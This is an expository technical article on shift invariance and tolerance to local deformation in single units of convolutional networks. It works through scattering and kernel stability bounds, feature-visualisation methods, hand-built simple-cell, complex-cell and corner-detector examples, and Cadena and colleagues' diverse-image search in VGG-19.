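# Shift invariance and tolerance to local deformation in the units of convolutional networks

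## What it means for a unit to be invariant, and how images can reveal it

A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, that applies the same small sets of weights at every position of its input. Such networks could read handwritten digits by the early 1990s, and since 2012 they have set records on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. To recognise an object, a network must give the same answer when the object is elsewhere in the picture or its parts have moved a little, so at some stage the numbers it computes must stop depending on these changes.

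A single computing element, or unit, of the network shows shift invariance (often called translation invariance) if it keeps responding when its preferred pattern moves as a whole. It shows tolerance to local deformation if it keeps responding when parts of the pattern move slightly relative to one another. People often mention the two properties together. Finding out whether the same units have both requires measurement and a careful definition of "unit".

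### One filter, many units

The standard layer, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe it, convolves its input with a set of learned filters and replaces negative results by zero. It may then take maxima over small neighbourhoods and normalise across filters. Convolution is the step that needs an example. Take a one-dimensional image of eight pixels and a filter with the three weights −1, 2, −1. Lay the filter over pixels 1 to 3, multiply each pixel by its weight, and add. Then do the same over pixels 2 to 4, and so on up to pixels 6 to 8. After the negative results have become zeros, the six numbers form the filter's feature map. Here is what comes out when one pixel is bright (value 1) and the rest are dark (value 0):

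| Bright pixel | Feature map, positions 1–6 | Unit at position 3 | Largest of positions 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 0 2 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 2 0 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 2 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the feature map is the output of one unit. The unit at position 3 depends only on pixels 3, 4 and 5, which are its receptive field. A second filter would give a second feature map of the same image. Each filter with its map is a channel, so a unit is one channel at one position. Many authors call a unit a "neuron". The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and ends in 96 feature maps of 55 by 55, so about 290,000 units share 96 sets of weights.

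Now read the second column downwards. When the bright pixel moves one step to the right, the 2 in the feature map moves one step to the right as well. This is shift equivariance, and Ghodsi, in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes it as f(g(x)) = g(f(x)): shifting the image and then convolving gives the same result as convolving and then shifting. It follows from using the same weights everywhere, and Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, derives the converse too, that equivariance forces a layer to share its weights. (Image borders and layers that skip positions spoil it somewhat.)

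In the third column, the unit at position 3 responds in only one of the first three rows, although the bright pixel lies inside its receptive field in all three. So the map is perfectly equivariant even though this unit is about as sensitive to position as a unit can be.

The last column is for a unit in the next layer that takes the largest of three neighbouring outputs. Its receptive field is wider, pixels 2 to 6, and it gives the same response to a bright pixel at 3, 4 or 5, so it is shift invariant over that range. Its feature map is as equivariant as the first one, so equivariance does not distinguish the two kinds of unit. Combining neighbours like this is called pooling, and it is the supposed source of both shift invariance and deformation tolerance. Receptive fields widen quickly with each layer. In one network that Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) tested in *Measuring Invariances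 in Deep Networks*, they are 11 by 11 pixels after the first layer's pooling and 31 by 31 after the second's.

A unit that outputs 2 for every image would pass any test that measured only invariance, so Goodfellow and colleagues also require an invariant unit to be selective. They set each unit's threshold so that about 1% of random inputs exceed it. They then take transformed copies of the inputs that activate the unit most, and divide the share of copies that still exceed the threshold by the share of random inputs that do. A unit that fires at everything scores 1, while a unit that fires at every shifted copy of its pattern but at only 1% of random inputs scores 100.

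### Shifts, deformations and phase

If a receptive field 40 pixels wide contains bright dots at pixels 10 and 20, moving both 8 pixels to the right, to 18 and 28, shifts the pattern. Moving each dot one pixel away from the other, to 9 and 21, deforms the pattern because the distance between the dots grows from 10 to 12 pixels.

Both cases can be described by a displacement field τ(u), which gives how far the content at each position u in the new image has moved. If x is the original image, the new one is x(u − τ(u)), in the notation of *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012). For the shift, τ is 8 everywhere, so its gradient ∇τ is zero, as it is for a shift of any size. For the deformation, τ goes from −1 at pixel 9 to +1 at pixel 21, a change of 2 over 12 pixels, so the gradient between them is about 0.17 if τ changes evenly.

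Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, put the size of the movement and the size of the distortion into one inequality. Write Φ(x) for the whole set of numbers that a network computes from an image x, and L_τ x for the displaced image. Then Φ is stable if

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\| \le \left(C_1\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty + C_2\|\tau\|_\infty\right)\|x\|,$$

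where the two norms on the right with the subscript ∞ are the largest gradient and the largest displacement. A small C₂ means near-invariance to shifts, and a small C₁ means that deformations do little. In the kernel-based networks that Bietti and Mairal analyse, the two constants have different sources. C₂ shrinks as the spatial scale of the last layer grows, and C₁ grows with the size of the patches that each layer reads. One can therefore be small while the other is large. The inequality is an upper bound on a whole representation, though, and gives no value for any single unit.

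Bruna and Mallat use a stricter condition, in which the bound contains only the gradient term. A shift has zero gradient, so the bound is zero and anything stable to deformation in this sense is also shift invariant. The two properties could conflict only under a weaker notion of stability, which requires that the response stay high when parts of the preferred pattern move slightly and unequally. This weaker notion is also the one that fits single units.

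Even then, shift invariance and tolerance to local deformation overlap. A unit that tolerates independent movements of up to two pixels in each part of a pattern must also tolerate a two-pixel shift of the whole pattern, since the parts may all move by the same amount in the same direction. It need not tolerate a shift across half the receptive field. In practice, the two properties therefore differ partly in how far the pattern can move, and a test that uses only tiny shifts would not clearly distinguish them.

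A unit can be invariant to shifts without tolerating deformation. Bruna and Mallat's example is the modulus of the Fourier transform, which records how much of each stripe frequency an image contains but discards where the stripes lie. Shifting the image does not change the modulus, but stretching it slightly can change the modulus by an arbitrarily large amount at high frequencies. They also explain that full invariance to deformation is undesirable because a handwritten 1 can be deformed into a 7, so "tolerance" is a better word for the desired property.

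Stripes deserve a closer look because so many tests use them. Goodfellow and colleagues write the brightness of a striped pattern at the point (x, y) as

$$b + a\,\sin\big(\omega(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta - \varphi)\big),$$

with mean brightness b, contrast a, spatial frequency ω, orientation θ and phase φ. Changing φ slides the stripes sideways and leaves everything else alone. If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, a slide of 4 pixels swaps bright and dark, and a slide of 8 brings the original picture back. A unit with one linear filter that matches the stripes responds in proportion to the cosine of the phase difference, so a slide of 2 pixels, a quarter of a cycle, takes it from its full response to nothing. A phase-invariant unit responds at every φ, as do the nerve cells in the visual cortex that physiologists call complex cells.

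Phase invariance is shift invariance for a periodic pattern. It is the easy case to test because shifting the pattern through one period covers every possible position, and the pattern fills the receptive field throughout. A pattern that does not repeat starts to leave the receptive field if it moves far enough.

### From one best image to several

To compute Goodfellow and colleagues' score, the experimenter must first specify the transformation. This is easy for shifts, since two numbers describe any shift in the plane. But deformations form an infinite-dimensional group, as *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification* (2014) points out, so nobody can test them all. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, object more generally that such a test can measure an invariance one already has in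 mind but cannot discover an unknown one. The alternative is to select images by how the unit responds to them, and then look at what those images have in common.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the basic method under the name activation maximisation. Training adjusts the weights of a network and leaves the images alone, and activation maximisation does the reverse. It starts from random pixels, computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to a fixed overall norm, and repeats until the activation stops growing. The step is

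$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where a is the activation and ε the step size.

Without constraints, optimising an image to excite a unit often produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing recognisable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys remedies, including penalties on roughness, blurring, and random jitter of the image before each step. Jitter may bias a study of position, because it favours images that still excite the unit when shifted slightly.

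One also has to decide whether to maximise a channel's activation at one position or over the whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) draw this distinction in *Feature Visualization* and used the whole channel for most of their pictures. As Cadena and colleagues note, an image that excites the entire feature map is shift invariant by construction, so it cannot show how units differ in shift invariance.

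The best image for a single unit shows what the unit selects but not what it ignores. For the unit at position 3 in the table, the best image of a given norm is a copy of the filter (dark, bright, dark) centred on pixel 4. For the next-layer unit, it is the same triple centred on pixel 3, 4 or 5. One run of the procedure returns only one of these images, and nobody could tell from it which of the two units it came from. Finding what a unit ignores requires comparing its best image with others that activate it nearly as strongly. Zeiler and Fergus objected in 2013 that the method gives no information about a unit's invariances.

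The obvious fix is to repeat the search from other random starts. Erhan and colleagues did this with nine starts per unit, in networks they had trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They concluded that a unit's response seems to have a single peak, and that displaying the peak characterises the unit well. The response may have a single peak, but it does not follow that the peak characterises the unit well. Cadena and colleagues consider a unit that responds to stripes at every phase with more than 80% of its maximum, but responds slightly more at one phase than at the others. Gradient ascent will reach that phase from different starts, and the resulting image looks just like the one for a unit that responds only at that phase. Agreement between restarts is therefore weak evidence of a narrow preference. Restarts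 are more informative for the next-layer unit in the table, because its three solutions are far apart and produce equal responses.

Real photographs can also reveal invariance. Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine strongest activations of each feature map over a validation set and projected each one back to the pixels responsible. The nine pictures for one map resembled each other closely in lower layers and varied more in higher ones, and they took this variation to show what the map was invariant to. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists several problems with using real images. The top nine may all show one type of feature among several that excite the unit, the collection may lack an image that would reveal what the unit detects, and if a bird on a branch excites the unit, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The method is also poorly suited to showing shift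 invariance, because the strongest activations tend to come from positions where the pattern is best placed in the receptive field. The patterns therefore appear aligned, and the pictures don't show how far a pattern can move while still exciting the unit.

A third approach also synthesises images but varies the starting image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) took all of the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and sorted them into ten clusters by the activations they produced near the top of the network. They then averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre and began activation maximisation from each average. For the bell pepper unit, this produced images of red peppers, green peppers, single peppers and groups. For hidden units, they clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches that excited the unit most. The method works when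 the images fall into visibly different groups, as those of an object class do. It seems less suited to an early-layer unit that responds to one contour at slightly different positions, because averaging such images would blur away the displacements.

Cadena and colleagues object that none of these methods explicitly aims for variety, and that they all underestimate the variety even for fairly low-level units. They, like Olah and colleagues, added a term to the search that scores a batch of images higher when they differ from one another. This raises another difficulty, noted in the 2019 survey, of deciding how different the images should be and how to measure that difference.

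Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, start from the same observation, that the images that excite a unit most are only a few of the many that excite it. They search for images that are as different as possible from a reference image but barely change the unit's response. In convolutional networks, the images they found were farther from the reference in pixel terms than those produced by shifts, rotations and similar standard transformations, and they preserved the response better. Tests with transformations chosen in advance evidently miss much of the variation that units tolerate.

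With several images per unit, we can compare shift invariance and tolerance to local deformation in the same unit. In 2009, Goodfellow and colleagues described a common view that lower layers learn invariance to minor shifts, rotations and deformations, and that higher layers combine these into something broader. On that view, we would expect units with more shift invariance to tolerate more local deformation, especially if pooling produces both properties. The mathematics of displacement fields does not guarantee this, so the question is whether the two properties occur together in the units of actual networks.

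## Four hand-built examples that separate the two properties

A unit may have both properties, only one, or neither, and a few filters are enough to build an example of each case. The cause of an invariance is hard to isolate in a trained network because nobody chose the weights. In the examples below, every response follows from a short formula. The first three are models of nerve cells in the visual cortex. Their filters have stripes that repeat every 8 pixels and fade out under a Gaussian envelope with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The fourth is the modulus of the Fourier transform.

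### A simple cell has neither property

Physiologists distinguish simple and complex cells in primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing in mammals. According to Cadena and colleagues, one linear filter followed by a threshold approximates a simple cell well. The filter usually resembles a Gabor filter, which is a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. Along a line across the stripes, it is

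$$g_e(u) = e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}\cos(\omega u),$$

with σ = 4 pixels and ω = 2π/8. The unit multiplies the image by these weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total by zero.

Stripes with phase φ have the form cos(ωu − φ), which equals cos φ · cos(ωu) + sin φ · sin(ωu). The filter is symmetric about its centre and the sine part is antisymmetric, so their products sum to zero. Only the cosine part contributes, so the total is proportional to cos φ. A shift of 1 pixel leaves 71% of the response, and the threshold keeps the output at zero for shifts of 2 to 6 pixels.

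Stretching the stripes by 10% about a point 20 pixels to the left of the filter's centre also reduces the response to zero, because it moves the stripes at the centre by 2 pixels. The same stretch about the filter's centre reduces the response by only 5%, because the stripes near the middle of the envelope move by less than half a pixel. The unit therefore tolerates a deformation only while the parts of the pattern stay within about a pixel of where they were, and it tolerates a shift to about the same extent.

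### A complex cell has both, for its preferred grating

A complex cell prefers one orientation and one stripe width, as a simple cell does, but it responds at every phase. The standard explanation is the energy model, for which Cadena and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Adelson and Bergen on the perception of motion. It adds a second filter with the same envelope and its stripes moved by a quarter of a cycle:

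$$g_o(u) = e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}\sin(\omega u).$$

Two such filters form a quadrature pair. The unit squares the output of each and adds the squares.

For the stripes cos(ωu − φ), the first filter gives A cos φ, as before. In the second filter the cosine part cancels and the sine part survives, which gives B sin φ. Here A is the sum of the envelope times cos²(ωu), and B is the sum of the envelope times sin²(ωu). These sums differ only by the envelope times cos(2ωu), a rapid ripple that averages out under a smooth envelope. With the numbers used here, the difference is a few parts in a billion. So A = B for practical purposes, and the response is

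$$E = A^2\cos^2\varphi + A^2\sin^2\varphi = A^2,$$

which does not contain φ. The table follows the stripes through half a cycle, with all outputs as multiples of A or A².

| Shift in pixels | Even filter | Odd filter | Simple cell | Energy model | Four simple cells added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
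| 3 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is a version of an older model by Hubel and Wiesel, who discovered complex cells in the visual cortex of cats. They suggested that a complex cell pools several simple cells that prefer different phases. With four equally strong simple cells at phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the sum varies between 71% and 100% of its maximum. Eight evenly spaced cells would keep it above 92%. If each simple cell squared its output after the threshold, four would reproduce the energy model exactly. Real weights and phase preferences would be less regular, so the complex cell would respond slightly more strongly to one phase than to the others. Cadena and colleagues used a nearly phase-invariant unit of this kind to criticise repeated searches.

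The energy model has another useful property. The average of two gratings with phases φ₁ and φ₂ is

$$\tfrac12\cos(\omega u-\varphi_1)+\tfrac12\cos(\omega u-\varphi_2) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\omega u-\frac{\varphi_1+\varphi_2}{2}\Big),$$

which is a grating with the same stripe width, a phase halfway between the two, and lower contrast. For phases 90 degrees apart, the contrast falls to 71%, and the energy to half. Once the average has its old contrast back, the energy is A² again. Only two gratings in exactly opposite phases fail, since they cancel to a uniform grey. Other weighted mixtures behave in the same way, so the preferred gratings fill a plane in the space of images, with cos(ωu) and sin(ωu) as its axes.

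Cadena and colleagues later use mixtures like this in their linear combination index to measure tolerance to local deformation, and they remark that a complex cell would score high on both of their measures. But the two gratings in the mixture differ only by a shift of the whole pattern, and no part has moved relative to another. A complex cell therefore passes a mixing test because of its phase invariance alone.

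The energy model tolerates some deformation. The 10% stretch about a point 20 pixels away, which silenced the simple cell, leaves the energy model with 91% of its response. The 2-pixel displacement at the centre does not affect its response, and the small loss comes from the change in stripe width. If the left half of the grating instead moves 2 pixels to the left and the right half 2 pixels to the right, the two halves are half a cycle out of phase. Their contributions then cancel in both filters, and less than 2% of the energy remains. The energy model responds well as long as the displacement changes little across its envelope.

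### A corner detector tolerates deformation but not large shifts

A detector that uses a separate complex cell for each part of a pattern can tolerate the parts moving in different directions. Cadena and colleagues built one for a top-left corner, with one complex cell for the horizontal edge and another for the vertical edge, each at a fixed place in the receptive field.

To put numbers on it, place the first cell 12 pixels to the right of the corner point and the second 12 pixels below it. Let each edge be a patch that matches its cell's filters. There are several ways to combine the two energies. Here the output is the square root of their product, so that it is zero unless both edges are present. (With a plain sum, one strong edge would be enough.)

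When a patch moves by a distance d, the energy model takes care of the change of phase, but the patch also slides out from under the envelope. The overlap between two Gaussians of standard deviation σ whose centres are d apart is exp(−d²/4σ²) of its full value. Each filter's output falls by this factor, and the energy falls by its square:

$$\frac{E(d)}{E(0)} = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

For σ = 4, a move of 2 pixels leaves 88% of the energy, 4 pixels leaves 61%, and 8 pixels leaves 14%.

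| Change to the corner | Energy, horizontal edge | Energy, vertical edge | Output of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Horizontal edge 2 pixels up | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Horizontal edge 2 pixels up, vertical edge 2 pixels right | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Whole corner 2 pixels right | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Whole corner 8 pixels right | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The detector keeps most of its response when the edges move separately by 2 pixels and loses most of it when the whole corner moves by 8 pixels. It also tolerates a 2-pixel shift of the whole corner, so only the larger shift separates tolerance to local deformation from shift invariance. If a simple cell read each edge, even a 2-pixel move across the edge would reduce the output to zero.

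Averaging two images of the corner that differ by a quarter of a cycle in the phase of the horizontal edge, then restoring the original norm, makes that edge fainter than the vertical one. This detector also responds strongly to the mixture, giving 94% of its maximum. In this case the mixture does correspond to a deformation, because only the horizontal edge changes.

The model simplifies by treating the edges as small patches. A long straight edge can slide along its own length without effect, so shifting a corner with long arms sideways would reduce only the energy of the vertical edge. The output would still fall, but by less than in the table.

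### The Fourier modulus is shift invariant but not stable

The Fourier transform of an image at a frequency ω also consists of a cosine sum and a sine sum:

$$|\hat x(\omega)|^2 = \Big(\sum_u x(u)\cos\omega u\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_u x(u)\sin\omega u\Big)^2 .$$

The Fourier modulus is the energy model with the envelope removed, so the stripes of both filters cover the whole image at full strength. Shifting the image by c multiplies its Fourier transform by e^(−iωc), which has length one, so the modulus stays exactly the same. This holds for any image that stays within the frame, whereas the energy model with an envelope is exactly invariant only for its grating.

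Stretching, by contrast, can change the modulus greatly. Take a wave of 0.25 cycles per pixel under a Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 64 pixels. Its spectrum is a narrow peak at 0.25, with a standard deviation of 1/(2π · 64), or about 0.0025 cycles per pixel. A 5% stretch moves the peak to 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375, a change of 0.0125, or five standard deviations. The old and new peaks hardly overlap, and the modulus at exactly 0.25 cycles per pixel falls by a factor of more than 100,000. In the image, the content 64 pixels from the centre has moved by only a little over 3 pixels, but a cycle is 4 pixels long, so the stripes there are most of a cycle out of step with the filter.

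The Fourier modulus of a slower wave, at 0.01 cycles per pixel under the same window, would change little, since its peak would move by only a fifth of a standard deviation. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) gives the general estimate that stretching a wave of frequency ξ under a smooth window by a fraction s changes its Fourier modulus by an amount proportional to s times ξ, so no single constant relates the change to s at all frequencies.

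This case differs from the complex cell because of the envelope's width. The next table shows the effect of the same two changes on the preferred patch of an energy model tuned to 0.25 cycles per pixel, first with a narrow envelope and then with wider ones.

| Standard deviation of the envelope | Energy left after an 8-pixel shift | Energy left after a 5% stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 14% | 95% |
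| 16 pixels | 88% | about 45% |
| 64 pixels | 99% | almost none |

With one quadrature pair, a wider envelope makes a unit more invariant to shifts but less tolerant of stretching. Units built this way would show a negative correlation between the two properties if they differed mainly in envelope width. This trade-off need not hold for all units, because there is another way to widen the range of shifts a unit tolerates.

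### Scattering transforms average after taking the modulus

The alternative is to keep the filters narrow and average their outputs afterwards, as Mallat's scattering transform does. Its filters are scaled and rotated copies of a wavelet, a short wave packet much like the Gabor filters above. Wavelets for wider stripes have proportionally wider envelopes. A 5% stretch changes every frequency by 5%, and the range of frequencies each wavelet responds to is also a fixed fraction of its centre frequency, so the loss is the same at all scales. If the envelope's standard deviation always equals one stripe period, as in the first row of the table, about 95% of the energy remains for any period.

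The calculation first convolves the image with complex-valued wavelets, each with an even filter as its real part and an odd filter as its imaginary part. It then takes the modulus, which is the square root of the energy model's response at each position. Bruna and Mallat call this step pooling over the real and imaginary parts. Finally, it averages the modulus over a window about 2^J pixels wide, where J sets the scale. The modulus has to come before the average because a wavelet's weights sum to zero, so directly averaging its output over the whole image would give zero for every image.

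Averaging discards detail. To recover some of it, the transform also convolves each modulus map with further wavelets, takes the modulus again and averages. Suppose the image contains waves of 0.25 and 0.23 cycles per pixel, and one wavelet responds to both. The waves interfere, so the modulus rises and falls every 50 pixels. Averaging over a large window would lose this variation, but a second wavelet tuned to 0.02 cycles per pixel detects it. Repeating the process recovers more detail, but the gains shrink quickly. For photographs from the Caltech-101 collection, Bruna and Mallat found that sequences of at most three wavelets captured about 99% of the energy.

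Mallat proved a bound on how much these numbers can change when the image x becomes x(u − τ(u)). Let m be the largest number of layers. In the simplified form that Bruna and Mallat give for images of limited extent,

$$\|S_J(L_\tau x)-S_J x\| \le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\right).$$

The bound multiplies the size of the displacement by Cm2^(−J) and the size of its gradient by Cm. Mallat's full version also has a logarithmic factor on the gradient and a second-derivative term in τ that is negligible when the deformation is smooth.

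A pure shift by c has no gradient, so only the term 2^(−J)|c| remains. For a shift of 8 pixels, this term is 0.125 with a 64-pixel window and 0.0625 with a 128-pixel window. In the limit of an infinite window, the transform is fully invariant to shifts. A 5% stretch about the centre of an image that reaches 64 pixels in each direction moves points by up to 3.2 pixels. With a 64-pixel window, the displacement term and the gradient term are then both 0.05. A larger window reduces only the displacement term, so the response to a deformation does not vanish. Mallat shows that a stretch by a fraction s changes the full scattering transform by at least s/2 times the norm of the image.

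The same two quantities, the size of the displacement and its gradient, help to sort the examples. A bound on the change in the Fourier modulus needs no displacement term, but no finite constant multiplying the gradient makes the bound hold. For the corner detector, moving both edges by 2 pixels affects the response equally whether they move together or apart, so only the size of the displacement matters. An 8-pixel shift affects the response far more, even though its gradient is zero.

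### How the kernel analysis arrives at a similar bound

Bietti and Mairal extended the argument to networks that look more like ordinary convolutional ones. Each layer extracts small patches from the layer below, applies a fixed nonlinear mapping defined by a kernel (a function that measures how similar two patches are), and pools the results with a Gaussian average. For n layers their bound is

$$\|\Phi_n(x)-\Phi_n(L_\tau x)\| \le \|x\|\left(\frac{C_2\,\|\tau\|_\infty}{\sigma_n}+(n+1)\,C_1\,\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\right),$$

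where σₙ is the width of the last pooling average.

In the proof, the shift term comes only from the last layer. Every layer is shift equivariant, so shifting the image by c is equivalent to shifting the last layer's output by c. That output is a Gaussian average of width σₙ, so the shift changes it by an amount of order |c|/σₙ. The layers are only approximately equivariant to deformations. Within a small patch, a deformation is almost a pure shift, and treating it as one gives an error proportional to the gradient of τ. This kind of error arises at each layer, so the gradient term depends on the number of layers.

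On this account, the pooling before the last stage mainly serves stability to deformation. Greater depth reduces this stability in the formula, but deep networks can use small patches, which lower C₁. For two-dimensional images, C₁ grows with the cube of κ, the ratio of the patch size to the pooling width of the layer below. Networks with smaller patches need more layers to reach a given σₙ, but this adds a factor that grows only as 1/log κ. With both factors included, the gradient constant is about seven times larger for κ = 7 than for κ = 3.

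Bietti and Mairal checked these dependencies with a two-layer kernel network on handwritten digits. They compared an image of a 5 with sets of 20 altered images and measured the average distance between their representations, relative to the norm of the original image's representation. The distance grew almost linearly with the strength of the deformation. Adding shifts to the deformations increased it further, but by less when the last layer pooled more coarsely. Larger patches made the representation less stable. These results all agree with the bound, but they concern small, smooth alterations of simple images, and they describe the whole representation rather than individual units.

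### What the theorems assume

All of these bounds require a gradient of at most 1/2, which guarantees that the deformation is invertible and does not fold the image over itself. Mallat's also requires a twice differentiable displacement. *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* (Nicola and Trapasso, 2022) proves stability for displacements only slightly smoother than once differentiable and finds that instability can occur for rougher ones. The separate edge movements in the corner example meet these conditions, because a smooth field with a gradient of about 0.17 can connect them. The theory does not cover a pattern torn along a line, as in the grating with its halves pulled apart.

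The wavelet must also satisfy an "admissibility" condition, which Mallat verified numerically for a particular spline wavelet in one dimension. Images have two dimensions, and *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Semi-Discrete Frames* (2015) reports that no wavelet known to its authors satisfied the condition in two or more. That paper proves a bound without the condition, for signals whose frequencies stay below a fixed limit. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (2024) points out a limitation of such general results. If a proof relies only on the network never enlarging the difference between two inputs, the stability comes from the signals. A slowly varying image already changes little under a small deformation, and the network does not enlarge that change.

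Mallat also requires the norms of the signals in successive layers to have a finite sum. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* shows that this condition fails for a dense set of signals, meaning that some signal arbitrarily close to any given one violates it. The sum can be infinite only if the network has unlimited depth. With at most m layers, it cannot exceed m times the norm of the image, and practical scattering networks stop after two or three layers.

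The larger gap is between these constructions and trained networks. Wavelets are fixed in advance, and *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016) notes that the filters in a scattering network do not combine channels. A filter in a trained network usually combines many channels of the layer below. Even the corner detector lies outside the scattering framework, because it combines a horizontal and a vertical channel.

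For learned filters with the usual thresholds, Bietti and Mairal bound the change in the network's final output by the expression above, multiplied by the size of the last layer's weights and by the spectral norm of every other layer. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can magnify its input. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 would multiply the bound by 1,024, and ordinary training does little to keep these norms small. The architecture doesn't guarantee stability by itself either. Bietti and Mairal point out that a network is unstable if a first-layer filter has fine stripes on a patch much larger than the stripe period. Such a filter is a local version of the Fourier example, and nothing prevents training from producing one.

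Finally, the bounds for scattering and kernel networks apply to whole representations and constrain single units only weakly. Suppose a representation has 10,000 equally active units and the same norm as the image. Each unit's response is then 1% of that norm. A guarantee that the representation changes by no more than 5% of the norm would allow any single unit, or even 25 at once, to fall to zero. It would also allow every unit to change a little. Two networks with identical constants in their bounds could therefore contain very different mixtures of simple cells, complex cells and corner detectors, and distinguishing them would require measuring individual units.

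## VGG-19: searching for varied images that excite the same unit

Cadena and colleagues measured single units in VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* and trained it on the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet competition. It is named after their laboratory, the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, and its 19 layers with weights. The first sixteen are convolutional, and the last three are fully connected and turn the convolutional output into class scores. Every convolutional filter covers 3 by 3 positions and moves one position at a time. Each of the five max-pooling layers keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 window, which halves the width and height of the feature maps.

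The pooling layers divide the convolutional layers into five groups. A layer's name gives its group and its place in the group, so conv3_1 is the first layer of the third group and the fifth convolutional layer overall. (In Simonyan and Zisserman's paper the label "conv3-256" means something else, a layer with 256 filters of 3 by 3.)

| Layers | Channels | Feature map for a 224-pixel image | Width of the receptive field, in pixels |
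|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1, conv1_2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 3, 5 |
| conv2_1, conv2_2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 10, 14 |
| conv3_1 to conv3_4 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 24, 32, 40, 48 |
| conv4_1 to conv4_4 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 68, 84, 100, 116 |
| conv5_1 to conv5_4 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 156, 188, 220, 252 |

The receptive field widths follow from the filter size and the pooling. Each convolution adds two steps of the current grid to the width, and a step is 1 image pixel in the first group of layers, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. Layer conv3_1 has about 800,000 units for a full image, but they share only 256 sets of weights, one per channel, so one unit from each channel is enough to study the layer.

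The 2018 study examined layers conv1_2 to conv3_4, a choice based on neuroscience. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, which first circulated in 2017, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) used each layer of VGG-19 in turn to predict the activity of 166 nerve cells in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys. Layer conv3_1 did best, accounting for 51.6% of the variance that any model could explain, against 31% for the first layer. Many of the cells were complex cells, so phase invariance was expected in this part of the network.

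### The objective

For each unit, the search starts from six images of white noise and changes all six together. It uses gradient ascent, as ordinary activation maximisation does, to increase

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i\neq j} d(x_i, x_j),$$

where n is the number of images and y(xᵢ) is the unit's activation for image xᵢ.

With the activation term alone, the search would amount to six independent runs of the older method. The middle term is a natural-image prior, which rewards images that resemble photographs. P comes from PixelCNN++, a separate network that estimates the probability of each pixel from the pixels before it. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability for a patch of any size, and the search can follow its gradient. Cadena and colleagues used a version trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-100, and set α to 0.0005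 after looking at the images that different values produced. The last term, which rewards variety, is the distance d between the two most similar images in the batch, multiplied by a weight λ.

The images must also have a fixed norm, set to half the average norm of ImageNet patches of the same size. Otherwise, the search could raise the activation just by raising the contrast. Before each step, the method divides each frequency component of the gradient by the square root of its frequency, which slows the growth of fine noise. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps.

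### Why the smallest distance

A batch of six images can have a high average distance across its 15 pairs and still contain duplicates, so the average is an unreliable measure of variety. Cadena and colleagues give the example of the energy model, which responds equally at every phase. They argue that a search for the largest average distance would put half of the images at one phase and half at the opposite phase.

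The table compares such a batch with an even spread of phases. It also includes an invented unit that responds equally to rings of any radius from 4 to 9 pixels.

| Batch of six images | Average difference between pairs | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Three gratings at 0°, three at 180° | 108° | 0° |
| Gratings 60° apart | 108° | 60° |
| Three rings of radius 4, three of radius 9 | 3 pixels | 0 pixels |
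| Rings of radius 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 2.3 pixels | 1 pixel |

For the rings, the average distance between images is larger for the batch with only two distinct images. For the gratings, the two batches have the same average if distance is measured in degrees of phase. Cadena and colleagues claim that an even spread of more than four phases has a smaller average than the two clusters, but this seems to be a mistake. In Euclidean distance between the gratings, the even spread has the larger average, at 1.49 times the norm of one grating against 1.20. Their objection to the average still holds for the rings, and for any other range of variation with two ends.

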